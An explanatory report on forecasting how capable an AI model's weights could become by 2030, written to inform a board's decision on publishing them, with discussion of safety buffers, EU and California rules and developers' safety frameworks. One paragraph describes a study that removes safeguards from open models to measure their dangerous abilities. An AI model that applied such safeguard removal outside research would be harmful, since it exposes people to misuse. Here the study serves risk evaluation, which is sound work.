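Barnett and Thiergart point out that tests of current systems can't predict discontinuous progress, because an advance may bypass the expected order in which abilities arrive. More data would not settle whether a breakthrough is coming, because a trend that has held until January 2027 shows only that no break has happened yet.

Forecasters can only roughly estimate how often breakthroughs occur, because a rate of one every three years is based on a single event in that time, the arrival of reasoning training. If breakthroughs arrive at random, the usual 95% interval for the rate is about one in 120 years to about two a year. The chance of at least one before 2030 could therefore be anywhere from 3% to over 99%. The board has to choose a number in that range by judgment, and no test available in 2027 can correct it.

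### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can also alter the result. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines a performative prediction as one that affects the part of reality it is about, either fulfilling itself or making itself wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. It became an industry roadmap, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of fast AI progress can likewise attract money and talent that speed it up.

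*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) has two simple formulas for the effect. In the first, the forecast pulls the outcome towards itself:

new chance = *α* × forecast + (1 − *α*) × original chance

Here *α* is the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1. If an event had a 20% chance, a prominent forecaster said 80%, and *α* was 0.25, the chance would rise to 35%.

In the second, a confident forecast makes the outcome less predictable:

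new chance = *k* × 0.5 + (1 − *k*) × original chance, where *k* = 4 × (forecast − 0.5)²

This could happen in an election if supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay home. If an event had a 90% chance of happening, a forecast of 90% would lower that chance to about 64%.

A warning can prevent the outcome it predicts. If a forecast of attacks on hospitals leads governments to replace the hospitals' old software, the attacks may never come, and the forecast will look wrong.

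The board's specification avoids part of this problem. It covers what a team could do with the weights, and a decision to lock the weights away doesn't change that. Its worst-case version fixes the defences at their 2027 level, so later improvements don't affect the answer. The frontier question doesn't avoid the problem, because a forecast that shifts investment changes which models exist in 2030.

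### Scoring a question that never resolves

Forecasters work harder when they expect to be scored, which is a problem if the question will never have an official answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) suggests scoring people on how well they predict each other. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into two teams that don't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their answer is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work carefully, the best strategy is to do the same and report the result.

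Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions that did resolve, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks later. They scored some participants against the real outcomes, others against a panel of superforecasters, and the rest not at all. On the main measure, people scored against the panel were as accurate as those scored against the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than the unscored group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range each person gave, the group scored against the panel did slightly worse.

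In a second study, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 pandemic policies would save. Their rankings for 2020 agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83, but this doesn't show that they were right, because both teams could have been making the same mistake. The forecasters' median for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

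*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, calls the results very promising. It also notes that the controlled experiment was closer to a related method, because participants predicted an expert panel rather than each other. The second study mainly showed how to run the procedure.

Karger and colleagues discuss four ways the method can go wrong. Forecasters may adjust their answers to match a bias they expect in others, put in too little effort, collude with a friend on the other team, or leave out something they know because the other team probably doesn't know it. They propose large teams to address the last problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%.

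That remedy wouldn't help much with AI. A researcher who knows of an unpublished training method would be right to raise the estimate for 2030, but would lose money by doing so because the other team couldn't know about the method. Both teams would also probably start from METR's chart, so their agreement might show only that they had read the same source. Other people's forecasts are also hard to predict when opinions are far apart. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts of the risk.

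Even so, the board could use the method for its fixed-model question, as long as it tells both teams to assume that a funded team starts work in July 2029, however promising the old weights look by then. If it simply asked "If someone spends $1 million on these weights, what will they achieve?", the answers would come out too high, because people will mostly spend the money if the weights turn out to be unusually promising. Karger and colleagues found the same problem in questions about mask mandates, which governments are more likely to impose when deaths are already rising. They solve it the same way, by telling forecasters to assume that the policy takes effect immediately, with everything else unchanged.

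## Setting a range and a safety margin for decisions

The board has to decide in January 2027 whether to publish its model, long before anyone will know which projection was right. The board needs one range for what the weights could do by 2030 and a rule for how far below the danger threshold the model must be today. The threshold is again 500 hours, a stand-in for whatever measure of harm the board has chosen.

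### Combining the projections

A forecaster can build the range in four steps:

1. Take the slow and fast projections as the two ends.
2. Widen both ends by the error that past forecasts suggest for a period of that length.
3. Lower any end that assumes more chips, money or electricity than developers are likely to have.
4. Add any large advance that the trend leaves out, with a probability of its own.

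For the old weights, the range runs from 54 to 128 hours. Past errors suggested widening a three-year forecast by a factor of 2.4 if yearly errors are independent, or 4.6 if the same error repeats every year. The smaller factor fits better here because the gap between the slow and fast projections already reflects uncertainty about the rate, and using 4.6 would count that uncertainty twice.

The frontier projections range from 1 to 106 work-years. If training compute grows only as fast as the supply of chips, progress will be about seven months behind the projections by January 2030, reducing the fastest projection to about a fifth and the slowest to about half.

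| Step | Old weights | Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Slow and fast projections | 54 to 128 hours | 1 to 106 work-years |
| Widened by a factor of 2.4 at each end | 23 to 307 hours | 0.4 to 254 work-years |
| Lowered for slower growth in compute | no change | 0.2 to 48 work-years |
| With a 10% chance of a cheap tenfold advance | 24 to 470 hours | no change |

The last row treats 23 to 307 hours as an 80% range on a logarithmic scale. It then mixes in a 10% chance that a cheap breakthrough takes the old model to around 550 hours, give or take the same factor of 2.4. This gives an even chance of passing about 100 hours and a 9% chance of passing 500. The frontier trends already include one such advance, the arrival of reasoning training, so they don't need this adjustment.

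Much of this is judgment. The factor of 2.4 comes from one forecaster's one-year miss about new models, since nobody has a comparable record for old ones. Calling the result an 80% range, weighting the slow and fast projections equally, and using 10% are also choices. Raising the 10% to 30% would increase the chance of passing 500 hours from 9% to 19%.

One could also argue for widening the top of the range more than the bottom. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, cites an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks. But the 2025 forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, so widening both ends equally is defensible.

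### A range or a set of scenarios

Planners often prefer a few scenarios to a range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, presents four for 2030, which the OECD developed:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | They quickly do tasks that take people hours, but make unreliable claims and need a lot of help. |
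| Progress slows | They are useful assistants that can use a computer, remember relevant facts and correct their own errors. |
| Progress continues | They do many professional tasks that take people a month, with only high-level direction. |
| Progress accelerates | They match or surpass people at cognitive work and learn new skills on the job. |

The report calls all four scenarios plausible but doesn't estimate how likely each is. It came out in February and used a doubling time of seven months, about twice the figure in METR's November update. On METR's test tasks, AI can already do longer work than the hours-long tasks in the stalled scenario. Even at the slowest of METR's doubling times, it would reach month-long tasks by early 2028. But the scenarios describe real professional work, where AI has done much worse than on tests, so the "progress continues" scenario is more ambitious than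 the test results suggest.

A range lets the board compare a probability with a limit, and scenarios help it notice what else would differ in each case. If progress stalls, methods for improving old weights may stall too, but the board's model will stay close to the frontier, so attackers will still want it. If progress accelerates, attackers will have far better models to choose from, but cheap ways to upgrade the old one will also come sooner.

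*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends using scenarios to focus on AI futures that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for an attack before agreeing on how likely it is. The review rates trends in compute and investment as robust signals, the continuation of scaling laws as a middling one, and specific dates as weak.

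That approach works for deciding what to prepare for but not how much to spend, because it gives a 1% scenario the same attention as a 40% one. Forecasters can sometimes supply the missing probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which participants estimated how likely AI was to make six years' worth of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in two years. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. A board could use those figures as rough bounds on the probability of the accelerating scenario.

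A published range may not show how uncertain a forecast is. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which draws on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output, projects that by 2030 AI will succeed at most text-based work tasks 88% to 97% of the time, by a minimal standard of quality. The range reflects differences between tasks, and all of it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. Reading it as a probability range would make the forecast seem far more certain than it is. The range is also wider than it looks, because failing 12% of the time means failing four times as often as failing 3% of the time. By a superior standard of quality, the range is 78% to 91%.

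### How large a safety buffer has to be

A safety buffer is the distance a developer keeps between a model's measured capability and the danger threshold, to allow for gains nobody has seen yet. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, developers set buffers in effective compute or in months, then look for a test result that shows the model is at least that far from the threshold.

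The board's gap, from 16 hours to 500, can be expressed in score, compute or time. In score, it is 31-fold. If the horizon doubles whenever compute triples, as the board's projection assumes, the gap equals about 230 times the compute. If better methods are worth a tripling of compute each year, the gap equals about five years of those improvements.

A safety margin can be set in compute, months or test score, and each unit has a weakness. A margin in compute suits a developer planning its next training run, but outsiders can use it up with a better scaffold and no new training. A margin in months is easy to schedule, but how much progress it covers depends on the pace of progress. A margin in score uses what testers measure, but equal gains in score don't always represent equal progress.

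The buffer a developer needs is:

buffer = *g*^*t*

Here *g* is the yearly growth in effective compute and *t* is the number of years the buffer has to last. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), compute and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace of progress would make that 81-fold.

| Case | Growth in a year | Buffer for six months | Buffer for three years | How long a sixfold buffer lasts |
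|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights, steady gains | 3 times | 1.7 times | 27 times | 20 months |
| Frontier, normal pace | 9 times | 3 times | 729 times | 10 months |
| Frontier, doubled pace | 81 times | 9 times | about 530,000 times | 5 months |

Anthropic once used a sixfold buffer. According to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), it admitted in October 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. It had instead relied on observation and rough predictions, which it thought posed little risk while abilities improved smoothly.

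A buffer of six was also small. Many of the enhancements in the 2023 survey were worth more than that, so a single one could use it up. That is tolerable if the developer retests every few months and can respond, but not if the buffer has to last three years.

### Publishing the weights or guarding them

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* criticizes forecasts for rarely showing how a decision would change the outcome, and recommends asking conditional questions. The board can ask such questions by using one limit for both of its decisions. Suppose it will accept at most a 1% chance that outsiders have a version of its model above 500 hours by January 2030.

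If the company publishes the weights, outsiders will certainly have them, so the chance is the full 9%, far over the limit. If the company keeps the weights and there is a 10% chance that thieves steal them within three years, the chance is 10% of 9%, or 0.9%, which is just acceptable.

The same range shows how much weaker the model would have to be for publication to be acceptable:

| Decision | Chance that outsiders get the weights | Growth the margin must cover | Highest acceptable time horizon today |
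|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 100% | 91 times | 5.5 hours |
| Keep private with ordinary security | 10% | 29 times | 17 hours |

Publishing the weights needs about three times the margin because anyone can then get them, whereas thieves would probably fail to steal private weights. Publishing also makes a mistake impossible to correct. If a test in January 2028 gave 64 hours instead of the expected 32, the company could move private weights to more secure servers, but it could do nothing about published ones.

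The calculation for theft has to allow for a larger budget, though. The $1 million budget was the main reason for giving a tenfold advance only a 10% chance, but a state that steals the weights could spend $20 million. If that raised the chance of such an advance to 50%, a stolen copy would have about a 30% chance of passing 500 hours. To stay within the limit, the company would have to keep the chance of theft to about 3%, so ordinary security would no longer be enough. For the same attacker, the security decision needs a smaller margin than the release decision, but the company may have to plan for a much stronger attacker when it decides on security.

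Given these numbers, the board should not publish in January 2027. It should pay for security that could stop a well-funded state most of the time and test the model again a year later.

Those tests should use a version without safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares the dangerous abilities of open models before and after removing their safeguards. In both families it examined, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the difference grew with model size. Two families with limited safeguards can't establish a general rule, and the measure of danger was a proxy based partly on harmless questions. Still, a company that tests only the release version of a large model may start its projection from a figure that is much too low.

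### What the EU and California require

In the EU, companies whose models pose what the law calls systemic risk can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter accept several duties that involve forecasting:

- They estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties.
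- They set trigger points for lighter tests, such as dates, amounts of training compute or stages of development.
- They reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, taking account of how they expect to develop and use their models over the next 12 months.
- They reassess it sooner if a model's abilities have changed materially or are likely to.

The date estimates are about the frontier case, so a company could make them accurately and still not know what its published weights will be capable of in 2030. The duty to reassess early comes closer to covering this, because a new scaffold can change an old model's abilities. The Code's preamble also says risk assessments should consider the software people may build around a model and the computing available to run it, as far as companies can reasonably foresee them.

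A year is a long time between reviews when the frontier time horizon is growing about tenfold a year.

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the full assessment before release must also include a safety margin for gaps in the evaluations and weaknesses in the safeguards. Companies have to fix their risk tiers in advance, but CSET notes that they decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. With a limit of 10% instead of 1%, for example, the board could publish its model on the same forecast.

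In the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that the Act suggests also counting the compute used to enhance a model before deployment. Work by an outside team in 2029 would come too late to be included. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, but a model released in January 2027 gets no such grace period.

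California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to promise little, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

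### What developers promise

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall without solving new scientific problems. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it hard to predict what a company would do.

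The December 2025 scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their practices. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since rewritten their frameworks.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, makes the clearest allowance for later enhancements. Its testers try to use scaffolds, extra computing and other aids to assess the systems people are likely to build with the model. The company sets "alert thresholds" to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress makes the buffer these thresholds provide inadequate, the company may test more often or change them.

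Google DeepMind's framework requires the buffer to last only until the next assessment. This is sensible for a model that stays on the company's own servers, but a stolen copy might circulate for years. For published weights, the framework lets the company accept the risk if it judges that the benefits of release are greater, without having to show that the model will stay below the threshold for any particular number of years.

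Anthropic's policy, now at version 3.4, requires a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also requires an extra analysis within 30 days if the company finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed. One of the policy's thresholds is a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research. This threshold is useful to forecasters because every safety margin lasts half as long when progress is twice as fast.

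Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to less than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. The current version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

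Both companies also set standards for guarding model weights. The new standard for misuse risks in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, but the board is worried about a state. For some of the most dangerous abilities, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt roughly Level 4 on RAND's security scale, which is closer to what the board would need.

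### Too much caution and too little

If the board is too relaxed, the harm could be severe and permanent, but too much caution deprives researchers of a model to study, small companies of a cheap tool, and defenders of help in finding flaws in their own networks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the losses from caution are easy to underrate because nobody can count the innovations that never happened. It also warns that planners can justify almost any precaution by pointing to an unlikely catastrophe.

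A simple calculation puts some limit on both errors. Suppose publishing the model would bring $50 million in benefits. With a 9% chance of passing the threshold, publication is worthwhile only if the expected harm after passing it is below about $560 million. That figure falls to about $260 million with a 19% chance and rises to about $1.7 billion with a 3% chance. The disagreement about the forecast therefore changes the figure by a factor of six, and the board's estimate of the harm could easily be off by more than that.

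A decision about releasing a model's weights should count only the harm the release would add. If the weights of an equally capable model are already public, withholding another set prevents very little harm. Google DeepMind considers what other models offer when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. But every company could reason this way, and Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

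The RAND review recommends assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines for security, because developing model tests too early does much less harm than missing a dangerous ability. This argument is convincing for testing, which stays useful even if progress is slow, but less so for withholding a model, which forgoes real benefits every year.

Waiting a year is a reasonable compromise for the board. The board gives up a year of benefits and some of the model's value as newer models appear, but it gets a test result before making a decision it can't reverse. The case for waiting weakens if the company keeps postponing publication regardless of what the tests show.

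### When to redo the projection

The board should decide in January 2027 what would make it abandon the forecast, because people are good at explaining away a bad result afterwards. These signs would justify a new one:

- The January 2028 test falls outside 19 to 54 hours, which is the expected 32 hours widened by a typical one-year error of 1.7.
- A new training method greatly improves several old models for less than $1 million. The 10% chance of a cheap breakthrough would then be out of date.
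- The frontier doubling time halves, or doubles, for long enough that a few unusual models can't explain it.
- Testers revise the benchmark, or the best models pass nearly all of it, so that new scores no longer continue the old series.
- Growth in compute departs sharply from the assumed rate, for example because investors pull out or chip production expands faster than expected.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests two broader triggers: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. At the current rate, the horizon on METR's test tasks would pass two working weeks by about March 2027, so a board that adopted the first trigger might have to act on it almost at once.

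The review also advises against tying an automatic response to any milestone, since AI has passed many that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy. The board can follow that advice and still commit to commissioning a new projection within, say, 30 days of AI passing a milestone, then decide how to respond once it has the results.

Low results should count too, or the forecast could only become more alarming. But a low result can also come from poor work, so before the board lowers its estimate, it should pay a second team to try, preferably one that hasn't seen what the first team did.
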